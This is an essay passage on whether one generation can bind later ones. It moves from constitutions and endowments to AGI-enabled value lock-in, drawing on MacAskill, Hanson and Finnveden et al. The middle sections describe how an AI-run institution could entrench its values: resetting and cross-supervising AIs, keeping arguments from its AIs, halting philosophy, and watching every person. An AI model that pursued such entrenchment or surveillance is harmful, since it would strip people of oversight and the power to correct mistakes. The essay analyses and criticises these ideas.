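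*A Partnership for the Ages* (Dees, 2023) defends Burke's idea but not all of his conservatism. Dees admits that nobody can enforce a contract between generations, since the people who break it are gone by the time anyone suffers. A representative appointed for the dead or unborn would be alive now and so have a conflict of interest. Paine had called the dead and the unborn "two nonentities" who can never meet. Dees answers that if people had to exist now for their interests to count, we would be free to take away our descendants' choices, which Paine strongly opposed.

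Dees also proposes that no generation should impose an obligation on another that it wouldn't fulfil itself. Under this principle, loyalists who ignore their own great-grandparents' religious rules couldn't bind Ada with a permanent law. But the principle wouldn't stop a generation that obeyed its ancestors in everything from expecting the same of its descendants, so Kant's objection is still needed in that case.

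Jefferson and Burke also disagreed about the lands that French donors had given to the Church over many centuries. Jefferson thought a legislature could authorize such gifts only for its own time. He compared the present holders to people who had bought in good faith from a seller with no right to sell, and concluded that compensating them would be generous but not obligatory. Burke defended *prescription*, the principle that holding property for long enough gives the holder a right to it. He had watched the National Assembly take property from bishops and monasteries, and he expected it to take other owners' property too.

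His worry holds even if the dead have no rights, because a living monk or tenant who has planned his life around a piece of land loses something if the state takes it without warning. But notice and fair compensation would meet that complaint, so prescription is a reason to change old arrangements carefully rather than to keep them for ever.

### Entrenched law

Legislators *entrench* a rule by making it harder to repeal than an ordinary law, usually by requiring more than a simple majority. Suppose the loyalists pass a family-loyalty law with 80% support, and support then falls by one percentage point a year. Opponents could repeal an ordinary law after about 30 years. If repeal takes two-thirds of the vote, they have to wait about 47 years, and for the last 17 a majority lives under a law it doesn't want. If support instead levels off at 40%, the minority can keep the law indefinitely.

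Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments altogether. The best-known example is West Germany's Basic Law of 1949. Under the previous constitution, a two-thirds vote could change almost anything, and in 1933 parliament used that procedure to give Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws. The Basic Law therefore bars any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. The Constitutional Court can strike down such an amendment, however large the majority behind it.

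Kant could accept much of this clause, because it mostly protects later Germans' ability to correct mistakes through elections and independent courts. A clause that protected a creed would take that ability away. This one still limits later Germans, since they can't lawfully vote to abolish elections. Under another article, the Basic Law ends when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would bind them even then.

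Germany's unamendable article on human dignity has also come to mean something its drafters didn't expect. In 1957 the Constitutional Court upheld a law that punished sex between men, and since 2017 two men have been able to marry, though the article's wording hasn't changed. Because each generation's judges interpret the text anew, it can preserve a commitment to dignity without preserving an earlier generation's view of what dignity requires.

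### Endowments

Private donors can try to bind the future with a *trust*, in which trustees hold property and must use it as the donor directed. English law has long limited how far ahead a donor can control who owns family property. Under the traditional rule, a gift is void if its final owner might not be settled within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. If that person is a baby who lives to 90, the donor's control can last 111 years. A loyalist could therefore make Ada's inheritance depend on her staying close to her brother, but probably couldn't set a similar condition for her grandchildren. Some American states have since abolished the limit or extended it by centuries.

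Charitable trusts can last for ever, so courts need a way to deal with purposes that become impossible or pointless. The usual remedy is *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", which allows a court to redirect the money to a purpose close to the original.

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. By the time a Massachusetts court ruled on the bequests in 1867, slavery was illegal throughout the United States. Jackson's relatives wanted the money, but the court directed the first fund to the education of freed people in the South and the second to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery. Jackson would probably have approved, because the new purposes served what he cared about.

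He had also left money to campaign for women's right to vote and hold office. The court refused to enforce that gift, holding that a trust to change the law isn't charitable. Most people would accept that cause half a century later, but the judges protected only Jackson's other cause, which had already won. A donor who relies on cy-près lets later judges decide which of his purposes deserve to continue.

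### How long constitutions last

A few famous cases can't show how well entrenchment works, because people remember the laws that lasted. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to count every national constitution since 1789 and found 792. They treated a constitution as dead if a government suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force.

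Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Half were likely to have ended by year 18, about 7% lasted less than two years, and only a fifth to a quarter lasted 50. They typically lasted 32 years in Western Europe, about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The United States has kept its constitution since 1789, but Elkins and colleagues note that the French constitution of 1791 lasted little more than a year.

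In the conclusion to their 2009 book, the same researchers call Jefferson "uncannily prescient" because their predicted lifespan for a constitution matched his figure of nineteen years. The match is probably a coincidence. If constitutions died because their makers did, they should last longer now that people live longer, but their average lifespan fell from 21 years before the end of the First World War to 12 afterwards. Moreover, the typical constitution fails after 18 years, when about half of the adults who saw it adopted are still alive to defend it, even by the high death rates in Buffon's table.

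The researchers then compared constitutions to see what helped them last. A coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end, and defeat in war raised that risk by about half. Courts with the power to review laws cut the risk by more than 40%. Approval by referendum or an elected convention seemed to help in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a vote rarely shows real support. Ease of amendment made the biggest difference. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend.

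These are correlations, and calm politics might make a country both more willing to make amendment easy and less likely to tear up its constitution. The researchers allowed for wealth, ethnic divisions and the level of democracy, but they couldn't measure everything that makes politics calm. Still, the result fits what happened in Norway, whose constitution dates from 1814. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credit its long life to how easily Norwegians can change it. This has let Norwegians discard some of the original drafters' values, as when parliament removed the clause barring Jews from the country in 1851.

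This is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve a value by entrenching it. If the loyalists make their law easy to amend, Ada's generation can amend it, but making it very hard to amend gives her generation more reason to replace the whole constitution. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 forbade any amendment until 1838, but the country adopted a new one in 1831.

### Who enforces the wishes of the dead

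Courts enforce ordinary contracts, but a constitution has to restrain the people who command the police and the army. Elkins and colleagues argue that it can do so only if enough people are prepared to resist a ruler who breaks it. Resisting alone would be foolish, so each person needs to expect others to join in. A written rule helps because everyone can see when the ruler has broken it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. He declared it void in 1937, and few Brazilians were ready to defend a document only three years old. Mexico's 1917 constitution limits presidents to one term, and the limit has held because Mexicans respect the constitution.

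On this account, the dead can give the living a rule to unite behind but can't make them support it. That should make Paine less afraid of ancient parliaments and the loyalists less hopeful about their law. Binding later generations can still do irreversible harm, because people may suffer for decades under a law that most have stopped believing in if a determined minority benefits from it and controls the courts.

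How long a constitution lasts is also an imperfect guide to how long its values last. Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation between a new constitution and the one it replaced was 0.53, so much of the old content often survived. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, but the researchers describe its government as authoritarian throughout. The Nicene Creed, which bishops adopted in the fourth century, has outlasted every constitution in the data. States and churches sometimes enforced it with great cruelty, but it also survived because parents and priests taught it to children who came to believe it, so the loyalists would probably do better to rely on such teaching than on a constitutional clause.

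Every legal device in this record depended on later generations to carry it out. Judges reinterpreted the German clause, trustees asked a court what to do with Jackson's money, and Brazilians stood by while Vargas cancelled an election. If a future institution, perhaps one run by AI, could interpret and enforce its founders' instructions without help from their descendants, the short lives of past constitutions would be little reason to expect it to fail.

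## How values could become permanent

To make family loyalty last forever, the loyalists would need an institution that kept enforcing it no matter what Ada's generation or any later one thought of it. The institution would have to be far more reliable than any that has ever existed.

### How reliable it would have to be

A value system with a 10% chance of losing its hold in any given century has an 81% chance of surviving two centuries, and its chance of survival falls below 50% after about 660 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need a risk of about 0.007% per century, or roughly 1 in 14,000.

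| Risk of losing its hold, per century | Time it has even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 660 years | 0.003% |
| 1% | 6,900 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 69,000 years | 90% |
| 0.007% | 990,000 years | 99.3% |

The table assumes that the risk never changes. If the risk instead starts at 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the value system has about an 81% chance of never falling, because nearly all the danger comes early. So a regime could last forever without starting out almost free of risk, as long as its risk kept falling like this.

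Past changes in values don't settle whether values will always change. Someone might be 90% sure that a value system will always face a 10% risk of being replaced each century, and 10% sure that some new technology will bring that risk close to zero. She should then give the value system about a 10% chance of lasting a million years, since it has almost no chance without the technology. More examples of fallen empires wouldn't lower that estimate, because they wouldn't give her a reason to doubt the technology.

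### Two routes

In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and prevent any departure from them. Or many groups in a stable universe could keep competing until the values that spread best became the most common.

People who value family loyalty could hope for it to become permanent in either of two ways. A world government might require everyone to stay close to their relatives, or families whose members look after each other might outcompete other families by raising more children, until hardly anyone else was left. A government could preserve almost any values, including ones that would die out without its help, whereas competition preserves only values that help the people who hold them to spread.

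Values can stop changing even if somebody could still change them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill points out that rulers might be able to alter their society but never choose to. He therefore prefers a definition from an earlier Forethought report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It counts a feature of the future as locked in when the range of ways it could realistically turn out shrinks a great deal, so lock-in is a matter of degree.

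### How a ruling power could keep its values

Finnveden and colleagues assume that somebody has built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and let it defend itself. They argue that the institution could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

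The institution would first need an exact record of what its founders wanted. Writing is a poor record, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, either a scanned human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing awkward cases with the founders. If Ada's grandchildren wanted to know whether a loyalty law covered stepbrothers, they could ask the stored mind.

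Computers can keep such a record from decaying. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among nine about once in 80 million. A meteor that hits a building destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would keep copies in many places, and eventually in space.

It would also need AIs that faithfully carry out what the record requires. When Finnveden and colleagues wrote, nobody had solved the *alignment problem* of making an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They think a dominant institution would only need to solve an easier version. Its AIs wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people, and with no rivals to keep up with, it could use very slow and expensive ways of checking them. Researchers are still working on much more modest tasks. *AI Value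 Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites recent work arguing that alignment research has neglected the problem of users whose preferences change over time.

An AI that starts out loyal might not stay that way, because it has to learn about the world to do its job. Learning could alter its values if they are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be. To guard against this, the institution could regularly reset its AIs to a state it had tested, and have AIs that had learned little supervise those that had learned more. For hard cases, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, tell them the facts in different orders, and follow the majority.

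Voting protects the institution from random errors much better than from shared ones. If a good argument changes one copy's mind, it will probably change the others' too, and the vote will confirm the change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution worried about this could stop its AIs from hearing such arguments. It could even halt philosophy or technological progress altogether. Values that made no sense on reflection could then last for a very long time, because nobody could reflect on them.

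Natural disasters are another threat. The report cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of wiping out humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. To have even odds of lasting a million years, the institution would have to be harder to destroy than humanity is today. The researchers think it would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. Machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

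Many past regimes fell because soldiers or officials turned against them, which loyal machines wouldn't do. At the extreme, the institution could also assign an AI to watch every person. According to the report, renting chips roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times what the world economy then produced. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold every decade, and the researchers doubt that any regime would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or escaping to parts of space it didn't control.

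Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it never meets aliens.

### Why MacAskill thinks it could happen soon

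In passages of *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Hanson's review, MacAskill argued that the values people adopt in the next few centuries might shape the whole future. He wrote that people could use AGI to extend their values by building AIs that shared their goals, by writing down exactly what future they wanted and having an AI bring it about, or by copying their own minds into computers. If one set of values came to dominate the world, perhaps by conquest, no competing values would be left to replace it.

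MacAskill's 2025 essay replies to people who think that nothing we do, short of preventing extinction, will have lasting effects. They can point to thousands of years in which almost nothing stayed the same. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He thinks societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, can't choose their successors' values, and can't build institutions that reliably do what they wanted. Wars, rebellions and inventions have also upset their plans. He expects advanced AI to make it possible to remove nearly all of these causes of change.

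Rulers who didn't die wouldn't need successors who agreed with them. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. People may also become able to edit their own beliefs, and a zealot might choose to edit his so that no evidence could shake his faith. MacAskill worries that such choices could spread well beyond zealots if communities pressured their members to show they would never change their minds.

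He doesn't think this requires a single world ruler. Two countries could agree to a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to obey it. Or the technology of the time might make defence much easier than attack, so that whoever first settled a star system could keep it indefinitely. But easy defence alone would fix only who owned each star system. The owners could still change their minds about what to do with it unless they also used one of the other technologies to fix their values.

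A government might also begin with modest security and improve it. Suppose it makes itself safe for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, then another 40, and keeps doubling the period. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If the government has a 10% chance of failing at each stage, it has about a 17% chance of getting through the 17 stages it needs to last more than a million years. A government with a constant 10% risk per century would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

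MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be. The reduction would be that large if, for example, there were a one in three chance that events settled everything and they otherwise settled nothing. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement, not a calculation, and it depends heavily on AGI arriving soon. He cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045.

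He has good evidence that some people would try to make their values permanent. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III began a crusade to eliminate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and no Cathars remained in Europe by 1350. People with more humane values may also feel they have to entrench them in case fascists take over later. But there have always been rulers who wanted their ideas to last forever, and they lacked the means to ensure it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Lock-in would require future rulers to be more capable of this, and Hanson disagrees with him about whether they will be.

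### Do immortal things keep their values?

Hanson argues that living for ever doesn't make something's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. People's values also change during their lives. Software never dies of old age, but programmers keep altering it and it gradually stops working properly. Hanson thinks there are many good reasons to doubt the idea that an AGI would store its values separately from everything else it knows, so that learning couldn't affect them.

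Finnveden and colleagues don't need to assume that AGIs would store their values separately, because resets and supervision are meant to work even if learning sometimes changes those values. They can also answer some of Hanson's examples. Clubs and nations change partly because new members replace old ones, which an institution of identical copies could avoid. Old software often fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, and a thirty-year-old game will still run exactly as it once did if a machine emulates the original hardware. But a mind that governs the world can't be isolated from change in the same way, so it must either keep learning, with some risk of drift, or stop the world from changing.

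Stopping the world from changing is a poor strategy for anyone with rivals, since a rival that kept inventing things would soon be stronger. So the argument that values will become stable depends on a takeover, or at least a worldwide agreement, and Hanson doubts that too. He notes that biologists long thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could produce a takeover, the one where a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined, and he considers it unlikely.

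Mortality may matter less than MacAskill suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons first. Immortality would extend a ruler's time in power much more if loyal machines had already removed those other reasons.

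Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that values could become locked in, described his own treatment of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He noted that no detailed technical report supported it, and that Overcoming Bias had criticized him on this point. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail about how an institution could keep its power, but it mostly assumed that the institution already had that power.

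MacAskill's later essay traces that power to AI, which he expects to speed up technological progress so much that a country or alliance with a small lead would soon have an overwhelming one. This requires that rivals can't copy the leader's methods or join forces against it in time, but it doesn't require one AI to outgrow everyone else overnight, the scenario Hanson argued against. Treaties wouldn't require a winner, but both sides would have to want to bind themselves indefinitely and understand each other's AIs well enough to be sure they would obey. Hanson's doubts about stable values seem less serious than his doubts about takeover, because a power with no rivals could be extremely cautious.

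His last objection is that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens could end lock-in, but they still count a state as lock-in if it lasts for millions of years before then. Hanson is right that such a state wouldn't last forever, but a billion years is more than thirty million human generations, so its eventual end would be little comfort to anyone Ada could think of as her descendant.

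### Values that win by spreading

Competition could narrow the range of values without anyone taking over or persuading others to change. For example, a thousand settlements in space might include 990 that are loyal to their relatives and ten that are indifferent. Visiting relatives takes time, so the loyal settlements might grow by 1% a year and the indifferent ones by 1.1%. After about 4,600 years, the two groups would be the same size, and after another 4,600 the indifferent group would make up 99% of the total. If family loyalty helped settlements grow, the loyal group's share would increase instead.

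Competition may not favour what people would choose on reflection. The inhabitants of a fast-growing settlement might all wish they saw more of their brothers and sisters. If they acted on that wish, their settlement would grow more slowly, and after a few thousand years the settlements that had kept growing quickly would vastly outnumber them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worries that without limits on competition, the ideologies with the greatest military power would suppress all the others. He also points out that dominant cultures tend to entrench themselves, so competition may favour cultures that are good at preventing further change.

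Competition might not fix values permanently, because which values spread best depends on circumstances. Farming let people live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and later inventions favoured other values. No set of values could win for good until technology and surroundings had more or less stopped changing. If settlers could easily defend what they had, the distribution of values might also stop changing before the fastest-growing groups had replaced the rest.

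AGI could also weaken the connection between a group's values and its success. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AIs might be equally good at gaining power whatever their goals. Settlers loyal to their families could then have their AIs expand as quickly as anyone else's and use the resources they gained for family reunions later. That would protect their values from competition, unless fear of falling behind made them keep postponing the reunions.

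Hanson expects competition to produce convergence only slowly. He thinks a central body with the power to regulate competition would produce it much faster.

### Feedback between language models and their users

Nobody has built an institution like the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI systems trained on what people say. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these conversations could gradually entrench opinions, because the models learn what users believe, repeat it to them with apparent authority, and then learn from the users again.

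They first built a mathematical model in which each person makes noisy observations of some unknown quantity and also consults an AI. The AI forms its opinion by combining everybody's beliefs. People treat it as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice, and the AI then learns the inflated result. Whether this matters depends on how much the AI trusts each user, λ₁, and how much each user trusts the AI, λ₂. With N − 1 users, the group becomes ever more confident in a false answer if

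(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens if both levels of trust are above 0.1, meaning that each side gives the other's opinion more than a tenth of the weight the other claims for it. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as groups grow, so the condition won't necessarily hold for a million users. Fact-checking would also make this outcome less likely. The model concerns a question with a correct answer, so it applies to family loyalty only if there is a truth about what relatives owe each other.

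Next they simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic such as whether population decline is good for later generations, consulted an authority that had read everyone's opinions, and then revised their own. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the simulated people never received new evidence and were all copies of the same model, so they may have come to agree much more easily than real people would.

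Finally, the researchers looked at WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted millions of concepts from it, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and measured diversity by how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. Their main results cover the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They then checked whether diversity started to fall faster when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since slower social changes would be unlikely to shift the trend suddenly on that exact date.

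Over the year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. At all three switches the researchers could test, the trend bent downwards on their main measure, though the other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for one of them. They also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the change came from different people joining. All six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

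Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. They can't show that the newer versions had learned from WildChat's users, and assume instead that those users resembled ChatGPT's users in general. Their measure tracks what people mention, not what they think about it. If everyone asked about the same election, measured diversity would fall even if they disagreed about it as much as ever.

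WildChat's users may not be typical. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Hicke and Tomlinson compared a larger version of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat contains far too many expert users, along with many automated requests. They also found that individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months. Most of the change in the group came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson studied what people used the chatbot for and how they wrote, so their findings don't refute Qiu's. But they suggest giving more weight to the estimates that follow the same people over time, which are the weaker part of Qiu's evidence.

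Experiments have tested more directly whether chatbots can change people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations could make people judge certain acts more harshly or more leniently, and that the effect was slightly stronger two weeks later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift in people's priorities towards personal concerns. Either kind of effect could still greatly influence society if people talk to chatbots every day. But a change that lasts two weeks is very different from one that lasts a century, and a chatbot that can push people in either direction could also help them change back.

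### Does a personal assistant slow people down?

Tomašev and colleagues modelled what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant. In their model, friends and changing circumstances influence each person's values. The assistant keeps a gradually updated record of its user's values and pulls the user back towards it. A stronger pull makes the user adapt more slowly. The researchers conclude that an assistant whose influence stays fixed risks locking in outdated values, and that a more adaptive one would reduce this risk.

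Their equations also show how much this depends on whether the assistant keeps learning. Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed, with no influence from friends or random changes. If α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is the rate at which it updates its record, the user's values end up 1 + α/λ times as far behind circumstances as they would be without an assistant. They are twice as far behind if α equals λ, and eleven times as far behind if α is ten times λ, but in both cases they still change as fast as circumstances do. If the assistant never updates its record, her values fall further and further behind, which is much closer to real lock-in than the delay caused by a slow assistant.

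It isn't always bad for people's values to fall behind their circumstances. In the model, people do best when the two match, but the researchers say this isn't an ethical claim and that resisting social change can sometimes be morally necessary. If circumstances began to reward cruelty, an assistant that reminded people of their old scruples would be helping them.

Each person's views could also become fixed while differences between people remain. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a model in which a shared AI makes everyone write alike, while personalized AIs can keep their styles different. Qiu and colleagues consider personalization as a remedy for beliefs too, but object that it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. If a loyalist and Ada each had an assistant that confirmed whatever they already thought, they would go on disagreeing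 without ever learning from each other. So a variety of opinions isn't enough to show that people can still correct their mistakes.

### What permanence changes morally

Most moral mistakes do limited damage because somebody can eventually correct them. Congress was wrong to put Prohibition in the Constitution, but Americans lived with the ban for less than fourteen years before it was repealed. If a generation fixes its values for a million years, any mistake in them will last that long too.

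That doesn't show that fixing values is always a bad bet, because good values would last just as long. The loyalist discussed earlier is 70% confident that adults have special duties to their siblings. If she could settle the question now for the next million years, she would run a 30% risk of a permanent mistake. If she waits a century, she gives up a ten-thousandth of that period, and the risk falls to 10% if people by then have a 90% chance of getting it right. If they would decide at random, waiting raises the risk to 50%. The longer a decision will last, the smaller the share of that time lost by waiting a century, and the more the case for waiting depends on whether later people will know better.

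Waiting is also risky if somebody else might decide first. Suppose a dictator might permanently impose the wrong answer during that century. If the chance of this is above about 22%, she should act now, even if later people would be right 90% of the time. People who disagree about everything else could all reason this way, and each would then have a reason to hurry in case the others act first.

Ada's generation would also lose the chance to act on their disagreement. Under an ordinary loyalty law, people could argue against it, break it or eventually repeal it. If an AI enforced the law perfectly, they could still argue against it, but they couldn't change it. Kant's objection to the church council's oath applies much more strongly here, because no council could actually have stopped its successors from changing their minds.

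The founders of a permanent dictatorship might not need to force anyone to support it, because MacAskill thinks they would probably have designed people who did. He also worries that values could become permanent without a dictator. Max Planck thought science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones are more willing to accept better theories. If morality advances the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might end that progress just by having children who agreed with them.

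Such children might be happy and get everything they want. The complaint on their behalf would have to be that they had a right to think for themselves, as with an upbringing that left Ada unable to question loyalty. If their values were permanent, there would be a further loss, because nobody could ever find out whether those values were mistaken.

The case for restraint as a fair rule between generations also becomes stronger as the number of generations grows. With a hundred generations, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being the generation that decides for the rest. A million years contains about 33,000 generations of thirty years, so the chance falls to 1 in 33,000.

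None of this counts against values that last because people keep choosing them. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* covers both a rash decision that nobody can reverse and the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and is still open to new arguments, though the two are very different morally. If people a million years from now still love their brothers and sisters, and every generation in between was free to change, those who want our values to last will have got what they wanted without depriving anyone of that choice.

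## Policies for keeping values open, and what they cost

Later generations aren't guaranteed the freedom to change their minds, because one determined group might someday be able to end that freedom for everyone. The loyalists, who expect to disagree with Ada's generation, can choose among four policies. They could *fix their present values* permanently, if they had the means. They could *let change run* and accept whatever values argument, wealth and competition produce. They could *fix only the procedure* by which values change, protecting elections and free speech and leaving the rest to Ada's generation. Or they could *divide influence*, so that loyal and indifferent people each run part of the world and neither group can overrule the other.

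Fixing present values makes any mistake in them permanent. MacAskill rejects this policy in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), because every generation has had people who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found their mistakes obvious. Letting values change freely needs no powerful authority, but it doesn't stop a dictator from making his own values permanent. In a more careful version, which Popper called "piecemeal engineering", people solve the most urgent problems one by one without a larger plan. MacAskill doubts that this would be enough if advanced AI brought many huge problems at once, since people would have no way to decide which to solve first. He may be overstating the difficulty, because people can often rank two emergencies without a theory of where society should end up.

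### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the future is worth 100 if the right values guide it and 10 if the wrong ones do. The loyalists think they have a 30% chance of being right. If they fix their values, the future is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37

If they keep the future open, there is a 10% risk that somebody takes over and makes it worthless. Otherwise, later people have an even chance of ending up with the right values. The open future is worth

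0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 49.5

Openness is the better choice in this case, but only because later people are more likely to be right than the loyalists are. An open future is worth 9 + 81q, where q is the chance that later people end up right if nobody takes over. That exceeds 37 only if q is above about 35%. The threshold is higher than the loyalists' 30% because openness carries the risk of a takeover.

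| Chance that present values are right | Worth of fixing them | Chance of ending right that openness needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 35% |
| 50% | 55 | 57% |
| 70% | 73 | 79% |
| 90% | 91 | Over 100%, so openness can't win |

A loyalist who is certain of her values should fix them, because that gives her 100 and an open future can't be worth more than 90. Anyone more than about 89% sure should do the same, however wise she expects later people to be. So should someone who is only 30% sure of her values but thinks they will drift so badly that later people have a 20% chance of being right, because an open future is then worth about 25. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so to change their minds we would have to challenge their assumptions. We would have to show the loyalist that she is overconfident, as Williams tries to do with his list of possible moral catastrophes, and show the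 other that people learn more over time than she supposes.

The example favors fixing values in one respect, since it assumes that the attempt would succeed and nobody would fight a war to stop it. The result also depends on the takeover risk, which with the original figures could rise to about 33% before fixing became the better choice. Most of the debate about open futures is over how likely a takeover is and how likely later people are to get things right.

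### The long reflection

MacAskill hopes to improve both figures with his proposal for a long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then work out what is valuable, and only afterwards do things it couldn't undo, such as settling other stars. Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, on Overcoming Bias, collects several suggestions for how long this should take, from the philosopher Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's remark in 2018 that it might be a million years. MacAskill wrote of many centuries in *What We Owe the Future*.

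William MacAskill wants people to learn from experiments as well as debate. Societies would try different ways of living, and fairly free migration would give some evidence about which ones were better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post on the EA Forum, quotes the other conditions for keeping values open from his book *What We Owe the Future*. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by politicians, and he thinks international laws might be needed to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest.

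MacAskill argues that we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the *lock-in paradox*. If a majority could abolish free speech, it might do so, and then nobody would be allowed to argue for restoring it. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill describes the long reflection as only one example of a state from which society could find its way to an excellent future, but he wants the structures of any such state to be hard to overturn.

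A fixed rule can protect people's ability to correct mistakes, as West Germany's ban on abolishing democracy does, so the paradox isn't a contradiction. But the procedure for correcting mistakes can itself be mistaken. In ancient Athens, a procedure that consulted only citizens might have protected slavery. A safe procedure therefore has to allow changes to itself, but any process for improving it could also be used to destroy it. Designers can probably do no better than to protect very few rules and make them difficult, rather than impossible, to change.

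Some of MacAskill's conditions also conflict with each other. Suppose people keep moving to one country because life there is better, until it reaches its population limit. Migration then no longer shows which country people prefer. According to the EA Forum post, migration can mislead even without a limit. If loyal families in one society raise many children, and those children move to a slightly more pleasant society that has hardly any of its own, the second society will look better, although it couldn't survive without the first.

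The post's main objection is that a long pause could make people worse at moral thinking. In war and commerce, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. The author expects that if humanity removed those pressures and also stopped economic growth, people would compete for shares of a fixed total, mostly by inventing moral reasons why they deserved more. Opinions might then spread because they were fun to believe or showed loyalty to a group. In the worked example, this would lower the chance of ending up right.

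The author's evidence for this is thin, mostly a comparison between universities and businesses and the observation that he knows of no great advance Japan made while it was closed to foreigners. MacAskill also doesn't want growth to stop. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he compares civilization to a climber on a sheer cliff who will tire and fall if he stays still. This objection is much stronger against a million-year pause than against a society that keeps inventing things and delays only a few irreversible steps.

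### Hanson's objection to a central power

Somebody would have to enforce even a short list of forbidden steps. A 2022 *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Bayesian Investor gives the example of self-copying space probes. Once several had founded colonies around other stars, getting all of civilization to agree on anything would be very hard. Nobody knows how small such a probe could be, so an authority that wanted to stop them would have to regulate anything resembling space travel as strictly as the United States regulates nuclear power.

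Hanson thinks an authority strong enough to do this would be a likely source of lock-in, and in his review on Overcoming Bias he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider that risk. A body that can stop nations from competing has no competitors, so its own values could last. He suspects that many people who support such a body believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose a fair competition.

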